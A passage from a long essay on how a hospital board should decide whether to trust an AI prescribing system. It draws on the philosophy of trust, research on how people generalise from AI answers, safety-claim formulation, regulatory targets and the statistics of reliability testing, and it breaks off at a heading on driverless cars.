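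Hume and Fricker's demand holds up best, though the board cannot fully meet it, since it learns even its own pharmacist's count of errors through testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise on which a hearer needs only enough reason to make reliance not irrational, provided the speaker really is reliable. That seems right for someone asking the way to a hotel, but it helps the board much less, because the board is trying to find out whether the source is reliable. A workable version would be for the hospital to have some reason for believing each source it depends on, and to have its own staff look directly at the most important matters.

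### Whether a short record reveals a character

Software is steadier than any pharmacist in one respect, because fatigue, boredom and personal problems don't affect it. If nobody changes the program, the system that writes prescriptions in July will be the same one that wrote them in June.

But a system that performs consistently over time may still perform unevenly across different kinds of cases. A careful pharmacist is usually careful with every drug, so her record with blood-pressure tablets is also evidence of how she would handle blood thinners. A trained model might handle blood-pressure tablets correctly and blood thinners incorrectly for as long as the hospital uses it. Its record supports the expectation that it will treat similar patients similarly, but not the conclusion that it is "a careful prescriber", because its results may not come from any general carefulness. Once the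 maker issues a new version, the record no longer supports even the narrower expectation.

Judging character makes more sense for a machine's maker than for the machine itself. A company that has repeatedly withdrawn faulty products at its own expense has shown how it deals with faults, although its staff and owners can change.

### Whether interest and fear still work

The prescribing system has no contract to renew and no licence to lose. Its output might include expressions of concern for the patient, but the hospital has no reason to treat them as evidence of a stake in the outcome. Inferences from encapsulated interest and fear of blame can therefore apply only to the maker and to any doctor who still signs the prescriptions.

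They do apply to the maker, which has future sales to protect. How far they apply depends on what the hospital can see, as an objection to Hardin shows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants them nearby for his sexual daydreams. He wants the relationship to continue, so he looks after most of their interests, but he ignores the one they don't know he is violating. On Hardin's account, he would count as trustworthy.

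A software company could be in a similar position without any ill will. Suppose its system tends to prescribe slightly too much of a sedative, and more elderly patients fall. If the wards attribute the falls to age, the contract is safe and the company has little commercial reason to look for the cause. Its interest in the relationship protects patients only from errors that the hospital would notice. The incentive therefore depends partly on the hospital counting errors, and a board that skips the count because the maker has "every reason to get it right" weakens that incentive.

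The incentive also disappears if the company can leave without losing much. Pope retells Aesop's fable in which an eagle proposes an alliance and a lion asks for a guarantee, because the eagle can fly away at any time. A company can likewise be sold, drop a product or go out of business. The hospital can ask for a guarantee too, such as insurance that still pays after the company closes.

Fear of loss depends on the contract in the same way. If the agreement limits the company's liability to the price of the software, the company may lose little except its reputation when someone dies. The pharmacist is afraid of making a mistake while she has the prescription in her hand, so she looks again. Even if a company has a great deal to lose, its fear influences what its engineers decide to test, months before a strange case arrives. When that case arrives, the doctor is the only person present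 who can be afraid, and the plan before the board would remove the doctor.

### Whether passing one test predicts passing another

If an AI system drives the examiner's route without a fault, the examiner has learned that it can drive that route and probably others like it. Whether it would recognise the child in the pumpkin costume depends on how its makers trained it, and the examiner can learn very little about that from the route. The system may be no worse a driver than the learner, and it may notice things in the dark that no person would. But its abilities need not occur together as human abilities do, so the examiner can't infer the untested ones from what they know about people.

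There is experimental evidence that people fill it in anyway. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people recruited online to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. The participants then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects including law, mathematics and moral reasoning.

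For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change participants' expectations about the other. When participants did revise their expectations, the revisions were regular enough for BERT, a small language model, to predict. BERT scored 0.81 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, while a baseline that knew only whether the first answer was correct scored 0.60. BERT also predicted that people would revise more often after seeing a wrong answer (46%) than a right one (32%). If that holds in hospitals, failing to record errors for a month would remove the information most likely to change people's expectations.

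People's inferences failed when they thought two questions were related but the model's performance on one did not predict its performance on the other. Llama-2 70B, one of the models in the study, correctly worked out an economic quantity and then failed at basic arithmetic. It also answered a question about Hume's theory of morality correctly, yet could not tell whether stabbing someone or taking away a child's games as a punishment was clearly wrong. In each case, seeing the correct answer had made participants more confident, as it would an examiner, about the question that the model went on to get wrong.

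Judging a model's abilities as we would a person's can make a better model more dangerous, as Vafa and colleagues show. In their example, two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, and its user gives it only arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. Its user concludes that it is good at mathematics in general and gives it every problem, including the single-variable ones. The second model does at least as well as the first on every question, but its user ends up with more errors.

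To see whether real models behave like this, the researchers compared eight of them with people's expectations. If a person believes with probability *b* that the model will be right, a right answer scores *b* and a wrong answer scores α(1 − *b*), so a larger α puts more weight on anticipating the model's mistakes. Each α corresponds to a user who gives the model a question only when she is at least α/(1 + α) sure it will answer correctly, which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. The researchers then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

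| Model | Score when the user needs to be 50% sure | Score when the user needs to be 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, the most capable of the eight | 0.569 (highest) | 0.379 (lowest) |
| Alpaca, a small model | 0.466 (lowest) | 0.392 (highest) |

The most capable model thus matched people's expectations best when mistakes mattered little and worst when they mattered a lot. The exact ranking is weak evidence, because the top and bottom scores differ by only 0.013 at the strict threshold and the comparison used 500 sampled pairs of questions. The expectations came from a BERT model that imitated the participants, each of whom generalised from a single answer, and nobody in the study deployed a model. All eight models are long out of date, but the mechanism carries over to newer systems. A system that does more things well gives people more reasons to trust it on other tasks, and nothing ensures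 that its remaining failures lie where people would look for them.

The board can judge the candour of the engineers who make the system much as it would judge anyone's, because engineers are like other people, but that likeness does not carry over to the software.

### How people weigh evidence about AI

Staff at the hospital may be inclined to believe the system before they have any record of its performance. In *A race to belief*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) gave 102 Colombian psychology and nursing students 30 imaginary situations in which someone needed guidance, and asked them to move a slider towards either an AI system or a human adviser. The researchers modelled each decision as a drift from a starting point towards one of the two answers, and estimated the speed and direction of the drift from the students' choices and response times. On factual matters the students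 drifted towards the AI system, at an average rate of −1.26, and on social matters towards the human, at 0.70. Their starting point was 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to neutral.

Researchers call this drift "evidence accumulation", but the students had no evidence in the engineer's sense, because they saw no answers from either adviser and no record of accuracy. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas suggest that people defer to AI on factual questions without enough scrutiny. That may be true, but the experiment cannot show it because it gave people nothing to scrutinise. The speed and direction of the preference are what matter to the hospital. Choosing a dose looks like a factual question, so nurses and doctors might lean towards the system simply because of the kind of question it answers.

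When people have access to evidence, those who trust the system more report using the evidence less. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 208 people judge eight factual claims with help from an AI system. For each claim, the system gave a verdict and a confidence percentage, and participants could click to open the two documents the verdict was based on. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. By design, half of the verdicts were wrong.

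The evidence was one click away, and nearly two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas in earlier studies, which offered links to outside pages, only 10 to 28% of people clicked. Participants still accepted 36% of the wrong verdicts, along with 73% of the correct ones.

Participants who expressed more trust in the system agreed with it more often (a correlation of 0.43) and were less likely to say they had based their decisions on the documents (−0.29). The second correlation is modest, since differences in trust account for only about 8% of the differences in reported use of the documents. It is also unclear whether trust reduced checking or checking reduced trust. Participants rated their trust after finishing the task, so some may have read the documents, found a mistake in the system's output and trusted it less. One participant described the opposite order: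 "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". In either case, the result fits Keren's claim that trust and checking each tend to reduce the other, and it gives the hospital a reason not to rely on only the doctors who distrust the system to check it.

The short paper *Caveat Usor* tries to combine the two. It accepts Nguyen's unquestioning kind of trust, but adds that users should stay ready to question an AI system again if signs of malfunction appear. This readiness does not include searching for such signs, because the paper treats searching as incompatible with trust. That may be enough for a navigation app, because a driver who ends up at a river can see that something has gone wrong. But a prescription for twice the right dose looks much like any other, so somebody at the hospital has to check for errors that may otherwise not show until the patient is ill.

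### Inferences the board may keep

The board does not have to throw out everything it knows about judging people. It can keep these inferences, each on a condition:

- It may infer from good results in the past that similar patients will get good results in future, provided that someone counted the errors and the maker has not changed the system since.
- It may infer from the maker's wish to keep the contract that the maker will correct faults, provided that the hospital would notice those faults and the maker cannot cheaply walk away.
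- It may infer from the maker's fear of blame that the maker tested the system seriously, provided that the contract leaves the maker liable for harm. This is a reason to expect effort, and the board needs separate evidence that the effort succeeded.
- It may take the maker's word by default on matters where an error would do patients no harm. On anything that could hurt them, it needs a reason to believe the particular claim, and preferably a sample that its own staff have checked.
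- It may infer from success with one kind of case that the system will succeed with another only if tests of this system have shown that the two go together. The fact that they go together in people is not enough.

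## Stating the safety claim and the proof that the stakes demand

Suppose the hospital repeats its month-long trial, and this time a pharmacist checks all 2,000 prescriptions. She finds one that could have put a patient in intensive care. The board member who favours the system calls this an excellent result, and the engineer calls it alarming. They agree about the count, but the board never decided how many such errors it would accept.

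Each of them can answer "Can we trust it?" correctly by their own standard. The board needs a claim that evidence could disprove. It should write that claim before the trial begins, because once the results are in, it is tempting to pick a limit that the system has already met.

### Writing the claim

A testable claim names the system's version, its operating conditions (the users, places, inputs and tasks the claim covers), what counts as a failure, the failure probability the board will tolerate, and the confidence it requires. For the hospital, it might read:

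> Version 4.2 of the system makes at most one seriously harmful error per 10,000 prescriptions it renews, when the drug is on the hospital's list and the patient is an adult who has had a kidney test in the past six months. The evidence must support this with 95% confidence.

The version number matters because a software update suspends the claim until someone shows that the old evidence still applies. The European Union's 2022 rules for driverless vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, require vehicles to record which software was running at each logged event.

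The operating conditions matter because the same computer operating system can be far more dependable at one site than at another, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. The EU rules require the manufacturer to set the limits, such as rain, fog, time of day and type of road, and the vehicle to detect when it reaches them. The hospital's system would have to detect when a kidney test is missing or out of date.

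Two pharmacists applying the definition of failure should get the same count. The board could say that an error is seriously harmful if a patient who took the drug as written would probably die, need hospital admission or suffer lasting injury. An error would then count even if the pharmacy caught it, because the claim is about the system, not the pharmacy's vigilance. The board would also have to decide whether to count a wrongful refusal, such as failing to renew an epileptic patient's medicine. Without a definition like this, "prescribe safely" is only an intention. In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2025) uses the term "under-specificity" for the gap between what people want from an AI system and the specifications its developers work from.

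Littlewood and Strigini list several units for stating a failure probability. A rate per hour suits a system that continuously controls something dangerous, while a probability per demand suits an emergency shutdown system that acts only when called on. Flight controls are most likely to fail dangerously at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may make more sense for them. The hospital can reasonably state its error rate per prescription, but it should also multiply that rate by the number of prescriptions it issues. At 100,000 prescriptions a year, the claimed rate amounts to ten seriously harmful errors a year.

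An average can also hide a dangerous group of cases. Suppose 1% of the prescriptions are for blood thinners, and the system makes a serious error in one of every 100 of those and none anywhere else. Its overall rate is one in 10,000, so it meets the claim even though it is dangerous to everyone who takes blood thinners. The board should set separate limits for the drugs and patients it worries about most.

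The 95% means that if the true error rate were above the limit, a test this strict would pass the system at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that 95% of prescriptions are safe, or that the system has a 95% chance of meeting the limit. That chance would also depend on what the board had reason to believe before the test.

The pharmacist's single error in 2,000 prescriptions neither supports nor refutes this claim. A system that exactly met the limit would produce at least one such error in about 18% of trials of that size. Supporting the claim would take about 30,000 checked prescriptions without a serious error.

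### Whose confidence, and how much

Tate (2021) argues that it is not useful to speak of trust in AI as a single thing, and instead poses three questions: whose trust is needed, how much confidence the possible risks and benefits require, and how much confidence the available evidence justifies in the setting where people will use the system. Tate wrote the paper, *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the US government on security.

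Different people need different evidence. A maker wants to know that a product will be profitable and that the liability is acceptable, while a regulator wants to know that it complies with the law. When American Airlines returned the Boeing 737 Max to service, it announced that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. Tate observes that this was irrelevant to regulators but might have reassured the public. The hospital's claim is meant for the board, and patients may need other evidence, such as the name of the clinician responsible for their prescription.

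The second and third questions are easy to confuse when a hospital badly wants a system. A shortage of doctors might justify accepting weaker evidence, but it does not make the evidence stronger. If the board lowers its requirement from 95% to 80%, it should record the change and the reason, so that nobody later takes the approval as proof of the original claim.

Tate's definition of a trustworthy system also includes its users. The system must work well and avoid doing harm when people use it correctly, and its intended users must dependably use it that way. Some AI tools for reading medical images helped physicians find cancers in controlled experiments, but in ordinary practice they raised costs without improving detection. The board should therefore run its trial on ordinary wards, where tired staff enter the patients' weights.

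### Why the stakes raise the bar

The best-known philosophical argument for demanding more evidence when more is at stake comes from Rudner (1953), *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Rudner starts from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be. Rudner would want much more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

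The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the risk of such mistakes "inductive risk", as Henschen notes in *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk*. The argument applies to the 95% in the hospital's claim. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook on the three common error levels, 5%, 1% and 0.3%, which had become established without any rigid theoretical justification. A board that adopts 95% by convention has still decided how often it will risk approving a dangerous system.

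One objection is that scientists need not accept any hypothesis, because they can report how probable it is and let others decide what to do. *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) defends this view with the example of a batch of polio vaccine. A physician is deciding whether to give it to a child, and a veterinarian whether to give it to a monkey. Both need to know whether the batch is free of live virus, but the evidence might be good enough for the monkey and not for the child. If a scientist simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis that it is, at least one of them may get the wrong advice, but if the scientist reports a probability, each can weigh it against their own stakes.

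Jeffrey describes how to weigh the odds against the stakes. Suppose a skater thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, and an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad. The expectation from skating is then 4 − 1 = 3, in Jeffrey's units, and from staying off the ice it is 0, so the skater should go. If falling in were ten times as bad, the expectation from skating would be 4 − 10 = −6, and the skater should stay off, even though the estimated odds of the ice holding are the same.

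Rudner had anticipated the objection, arguing that a scientist who reports that the probability is *p* has accepted the hypothesis that it is *p*, and so has still made a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities, but admitted that this was among the most serious difficulties for the view and that such difficulties might be fatal to it.

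For the hospital, Jeffrey's division of labour is the better policy, though Rudner is right that it is never complete. A testing laboratory could report that 30,000 prescriptions without a serious error support a limit of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, or about one in 6,500 with 99%, and let the board decide whether the system is safe enough. But somebody at the laboratory has to decide whether a borderline overdose was "seriously harmful", and someone who worries more about patients will count more overdoses as serious. The laboratory can reduce this problem by listing the borderline cases separately. *Epistemic Virtues* denies that Rudner's essay shows that scientists as such make value judgements. The board doesn't need to settle that dispute, because it has to approve or refuse the system and cannot just report a probability.

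### Whether stakes change what the board knows

More recent philosophers have asked whether high stakes change only what people should do, or also what they know. Fantl and McGrath, in *Pragmatic Encroachment*, hold that they change both, and discuss two cases from Keith DeRose. Keith wants to deposit his pay cheque on Saturday instead of queuing on Friday, and he remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. If little depends on it, he seems to know that the bank will be open. If a large cheque will bounce unless he deposits the money in time, he seems not to know and ought to go in and ask, although his evidence is the same.

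Fantl and McGrath give an argument that doesn't rest on these intuitions. They argue that people can know things without being certain of them, and that a small uncertainty can affect what someone should do if enough depends on it. They also argue that anyone who knows which option will turn out best is justified in taking it. When the large cheque is at risk, Keith is not justified in waiting until Saturday. He therefore doesn't know that waiting is best, so he doesn't know that the bank will be open.

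DeRose instead holds that in these cases the stakes change what Keith means by "know", not whether he knows. Baron Reed holds that the stakes change only the standard for action. Dartmouth's *WRIT 5.04* (2022) discusses an example in which Sasha and Jamie both know that a cake contains no nuts, but Sasha still cannot safely eat it. *Defeating pragmatic encroachment?* argues that two ways of keeping knowledge separate from the stakes fail. One of them lets the stakes override a reason that the person still has.

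All of these philosophers can agree that Keith should go in and check when a lot depends on it, so the board can ask for evidence without settling their dispute. But the dispute affects how the board should treat another hospital's verdict. If Fantl and McGrath are right, a clinic that uses the system only for skin creams might truly say it knows the system is safe, while a hospital that uses it to prescribe blood thinners could not say so on the same evidence. The hospital should ask the clinic for its figures rather than its conclusion, as Jeffrey would also advise.

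Jason Stanley goes further and holds that the stakes also change a person's evidence and probabilities. Fantl and McGrath reply that offering someone a large bet on a die does not make a six any less likely. This seems right, so the stakes should affect how low an error rate the board demands and how sure it needs to be, but not its estimate of how often the system errs.

### The engineers' graded targets

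Engineers have built numerical versions of Rudner's principle into their standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on aircraft systems, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sorts failures by severity and allows a lower probability for each more severe class.

| Severity of the failure | Effect on people aboard | Highest probability per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
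| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious injury or death for a few people other than the crew | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a rate of one failure in a billion hours still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. That fleet would fly about 100 million hours if each aircraft flew some 3,300 hours a year. The rate comes from a target for the whole aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from less than one accident in 10 million hours and assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each condition can account for only a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion hours.

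IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sets failure targets by "safety integrity level". At level 1, a protective function that acts once a year or less, such as an emergency valve, may fail between one in 10 and one in 100 of the times it is needed. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so level 4 allows between one failure in 10,000 and one in 100,000. For functions that act more often or run continuously, the standard instead limits dangerous failures per hour, from one in 100,000 hours at level 1 to one in 100 million hours at level 4.

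The hospital's claim should be judged on the hourly scale, because the prescribing system is used far more often than an emergency valve. At 100,000 prescriptions a year, one failure in 10,000 means a serious error about every 900 hours, which is over 100 times too often for even the lowest level on that scale. A maker could make the same claim look impressive by using the first scale, where it falls at the strict end of level 3. The hourly comparison is rough, because the hospital's failures each harm one patient and the standard sets levels by how much a function must reduce a particular risk. Still, an engineer from a chemical plant would probably want either a stricter claim or an independent check on doses.

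However, engineers do not treat these numbers as sufficient. The FAA describes them as a supplement to engineering and operational judgement, and warns that a design which meets them may still not comply. A single failure must not be catastrophic, however small its calculated probability, except in a few extreme circumstances. For some emergency evacuation equipment, the agency requires particular design features instead of a probability, because too many factors can lead to an evacuation. Littlewood and Strigini also note that the one-in-a-billion requirement excluded software faults when they wrote, so it did not then set a precedent for proving software safe by numbers.

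### What to compare the system with

One serious error in 10,000 is an absolute limit that does not depend on how often doctors make the same mistakes. Habli defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI, and holds that judging a risk acceptable requires asking "to whom" and "given what else", where the second question covers the alternatives.

Suppose the hospital's doctors, working without the system, make five seriously harmful errors in every 10,000 prescriptions, and thorough testing shows that the system makes two. The system does not meet the board's claim, but rejecting it would mean three more seriously harmful errors in every 10,000 prescriptions. Littlewood and Strigini, who are sceptical that software can be proved extremely reliable, make a similar point about surgery. Human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot would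 reduce the risk in many cases, partly by operating where a surgeon could not.

Rudner's argument applies to refusals too, since it concerns the seriousness of a mistake in accepting *or rejecting* a hypothesis. Someone who demands overwhelming proof before approving a system, and none before refusing it, is assuming that refusal does no harm. Jeffrey discusses minimax, the rule of choosing the option whose greatest risk is smallest, and considers it too pessimistic as a general policy because following it means acting as if nature were an opponent. Jeffrey accepts that people sometimes do well to be as cautious as possible, but had no account of when. Even minimax would not automatically favour refusing the system, because the worst outcome of refusal might be that a patient runs out of heart medicine while waiting for an appointment.

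Comparing the system with human performance is also difficult. The hospital would have to count its doctors' errors in the same way as the system's, and many hospitals probably have no such count. It would also have to decide whether the standard should be its average doctor or a careful one. Habli warns against using clinicians' past performance, taken out of context, as the main benchmark, because it may not fit new or unforeseen situations.

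The board also needs to compare the system alone with the system and a doctor together. During the trial, the system drafted each prescription and a doctor signed it, and the proposal is to remove the doctor. The two together may do better than either alone. If they make one serious error in 10,000 prescriptions, removing the doctor would double the number of serious errors, even though the system does better than doctors working without it. The maker will naturally prefer to compare the system with unaided doctors, but that comparison would not show the increase.

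Habli's other question, acceptable to whom, matters when the total number of errors falls but some patients do worse. A system might prevent many errors among healthy adults but cause a few more among people on dialysis, who would bear a risk for everyone else's benefit. The board could require the system to do at least as well as current practice for each main group of patients, and keep an absolute limit on the worst errors. The board should relax either requirement only if patients would otherwise go without treatment.

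### What current rules require

Aviation has the most explicit numbers. The probabilities in the FAA's current guidance, issued on 30 August 2024, are one accepted way to show compliance with the US rule for large aircraft. A manufacturer has to show that each catastrophic failure is "extremely improbable", usually through both calculation and engineering judgement.

The EU's rules of 5 August 2022 require a driverless road vehicle to be free of unreasonable safety risks compared with similar transport services. The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data and how competent, careful people drive. A footnote gives an indicative figure of one death in 10 million hours of operation, but the manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify it. The aviation target for a whole aircraft is a similar figure, but it counts accidents rather than deaths, and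 one aircraft accident can kill hundreds of people.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment of 3 March 2026, added stricter tests for cars that park themselves. The approval authority, not the manufacturer, sets the pass and fail criteria, and the car must avoid hitting anyone or anything in its path. Regulators can require the car to avoid all collisions because it operates in such narrow conditions, staying within a parking area and never exceeding 30 km/h.

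The United Nations body for vehicle regulations adopted the first worldwide rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that the vehicle must perform at least as well as a competent human driver and pose no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must also have an audited system for managing safety and keep monitoring its vehicles on the road. The draft relied on a safety case, an assurance case for the claim that the vehicle is safe enough, rather than a single numerical threshold, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The international motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), calls the rules a beginning and not a definitive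 validation of the technology.

Medical law weighs benefit against risk. In the United States, since 1976, makers of the riskiest devices have had to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness, which requires valid scientific evidence that the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks in the intended use. Many less risky devices need only be substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 26 May 2021, likewise requires that the benefits to patients justify the risks. Neither law gives a maximum error rate for prescribing software. Utah's acne pilot has a schedule of physicians' checks, but the schedule sets no limit on errors. The hospital's board would have to choose that limit itself and defend it to the patients who bear the risk.

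## Calculating how much testing would be enough

The board wants 95% confidence that the system makes at most one seriously harmful error per 10,000 prescriptions. Those two numbers determine how many prescriptions the hospital has to check, which is a large number but a feasible one. For the failure rates required in aviation, the same calculation gives a test lasting hundreds of thousands of years.

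### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the system has the same chance, *p*, of making a serious error on every prescription, and no prescription affects another. The chance that a prescription has no serious error is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* in a row have none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A system exactly at the board's limit would have an 82% chance of handling 2,000 prescriptions without a serious error, so a month without one is only weak evidence that the system's error rate is below the limit.

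The board wants a test that a system at the limit would pass no more than 5% of the time. For any confidence *C*, the run must be long enough that

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 0.0001 and *C* at 0.95, *n* is about 30,000. When *p* is small, *n* is about 3/*p* for 95% confidence and 4.6/*p* for 99%, so a limit ten times stricter needs a test ten times longer.

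This rule assumes a perfect result, and a good system can miss it by bad luck. If the true rate were one in 100,000, ten times better than the board requires, the system would still make at least one serious error in 30,000 prescriptions about a quarter of the time. The board can allow for this by planning a longer test that tolerates an error or two. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report on driverless cars, give the formula, which adds up the chances of no failures, one failure and so on up to the number allowed. For the hospital's claim it gives these figures:

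| Serious errors allowed | Prescriptions needed for 95% confidence | Chance that a system with a true rate of one in 100,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30,000 | 74% |
| One | 47,000 | 92% |
| Two | 63,000 | 97% |

The board has to choose a row before the test begins. Suppose it plans for 30,000 prescriptions but will extend the test to 47,000 if it finds one error, and pass the system if it finds no more. A system exactly at the limit then has two chances to pass, and passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. The board also has to count the serious error the pharmacist found in a month of 2,000 prescriptions, if the maker has not changed the system since. In that case the hospital needs about 47,000 prescriptions in all, with no further serious error.

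At the trial's pace of 2,000 prescriptions a month, checking 30,000 would take 15 months. If the pharmacist spent five minutes on each, the work would take 2,500 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work for one person. The maker could reasonably pay for this, since the cost would be small compared with that of a drug trial.

Separate limits for dangerous drugs are harder to test. If blood thinners make up 1% of the hospital's 100,000 prescriptions a year, that is 1,000 cases, and showing that the system meets the one-in-10,000 limit for that group would take 30 years. The hospital could pool its cases with other hospitals or use old records. It could also accept a limit of one in 1,000 for blood thinners, which would take three years to test but give weaker assurance for the patients most at risk. Until it has enough cases, it would be simpler for a doctor to keep signing those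 prescriptions.

### Failure rates of one in a billion

The FAA's guidance allows a catastrophic failure roughly once in a billion flight hours. If each hour counts as one trial, the zero-failure rule requires about 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take a single machine running continuously about 340,000 years.

Testing many copies at once shortens the wait, but not by enough. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considers a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour flights. Running one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and running 10,000 copies until the first one failed would take 114 years. Butler and Finelli observed that these systems are so expensive that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies. They concluded that nobody can establish such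 low failure rates by testing, and that engineers are left with two unappealing options: accept less demanding requirements or give up measuring whether systems meet them.

Regulators had already approved aircraft without such a measurement. *Design for Validation* (Johnson and Butler, 1991) quotes Brian Perry of the British Civil Aviation Authority, which certified the Airbus A320 although it could not fully verify that the software had no errors: "It's not satisfactory, but it's a fact of life." The certifiers mostly examined how the company had developed the software.

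Faster testing helps only some systems. Butler and Finelli calculate that if software receives one input a day in use and a tester can run an input in a tenth of a second, the million-year test would take 1.3 years. A flight-control program receives ten or more inputs a second, so testers gain almost nothing. The prescribing system receives inputs slowly, and a computer could probably work through 30,000 old patient records in a day or so. But someone still has to decide whether each answer was right, and the pharmacist could not work through the records that quickly.

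Finding and fixing faults does not solve the problem either. Littlewood and Strigini followed the testing of a military-style command and control system whose developers repaired it after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units of running time, but the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units.

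Each later fault takes longer to find, and removing it helps less, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. This is a particular worry with a trained model, because retraining it to correct its answers about one drug may change its answers about others.

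### Why a second program does not solve it

Engineers protect aircraft from component failures by installing several copies of a component and using the majority output. If three computers each fail once in a million operations, and their failures are unrelated, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion operations. Applying this method to software would mean having three teams write separate programs for the same job, and the same calculation would work only if the programs' failures were also unrelated. Testers would then need to measure only the modest failure rate of each program, and could use those rates to calculate how often two would fail together.

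Butler and Finelli object that multiplying the programs' failure rates works only if the programs fail independently, which nobody can show with a practicable amount of testing. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, any two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the programs shared some mistakes, they might fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. A tester who ran them for a hundred years would probably see no joint failure in either case. To rule out the higher rate, the tester would have to measure joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing a single very reliable program.

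There is also evidence that separately written programs share mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on average seven times per 10,000 inputs, but failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reports that Les Hatton calculated from the same data that a vote among three versions would still reduce failures five- to nine-fold. That is a worthwhile gain, but very small compared with the gain expected if failures were independent and their probabilities could be multiplied.

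Littlewood and Strigini explain that programs written independently can still fail together, because some inputs are hard for any programmer to handle correctly. Suppose 1% of patients are hard cases, and two prescribing systems each independently get one in ten of those wrong and make no other errors. Each system then errs once in 1,000 prescriptions. Both err on the same patient once in 10,000 prescriptions, a hundred times more often than the one in a million obtained by multiplying their error rates, because all their mistakes fall among the same 1% of patients.

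A vendor may offer a hospital a second AI model to check the first. The second model could catch many errors, especially if it works differently. But the hospital should count the errors that get past both models rather than accept a figure calculated by multiplying their separate error rates.

### What a clean record predicts

A confidence level describes the test, but a board may prefer to ask how likely the system is to keep working. Littlewood and Strigini answer this with Bayesian statistics, which start from a person's beliefs before the test and revise them with the results. For someone who begins with no idea how reliable a system is, the chance of *t* further hours without failure, after *t*₀ hours without one, is

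*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

If an observer starts from ignorance and sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failure, there is only an even chance that it will run for another 1,000. To have an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer must first see a billion. Knowledge of how engineers designed the system can justify more initial confidence, but someone has to defend that confidence. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, an observer who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours after testing for only 1,000 must have believed before the test that the chance was already almost even.

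After the hospital's 30,000 prescriptions without a serious error, the same formula gives only about a 23% chance that the next 100,000, a full year's worth, will also be free of one. The board could reasonably approve the system on that record, but it should expect a serious error within the year and decide beforehand how it will respond.

*Prior to Trust*, by Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero, distinguishes two kinds of trust in AI. A person has the first when the system's test results match what she expected of it. The second also requires that its output fit what she already believes. In the paper's example, an image classifier that has done well in tests labels a Siberian husky a wolf. A dog trainer may still trust the classifier in the first sense, since one mistake barely changes its record, but refuse to act on this answer. A pharmacist should likewise reject a dose she can see is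 wrong, whatever the system's error rate. But the board is proposing to remove the people who apply that background knowledge to each prescription.

### The case of driverless cars

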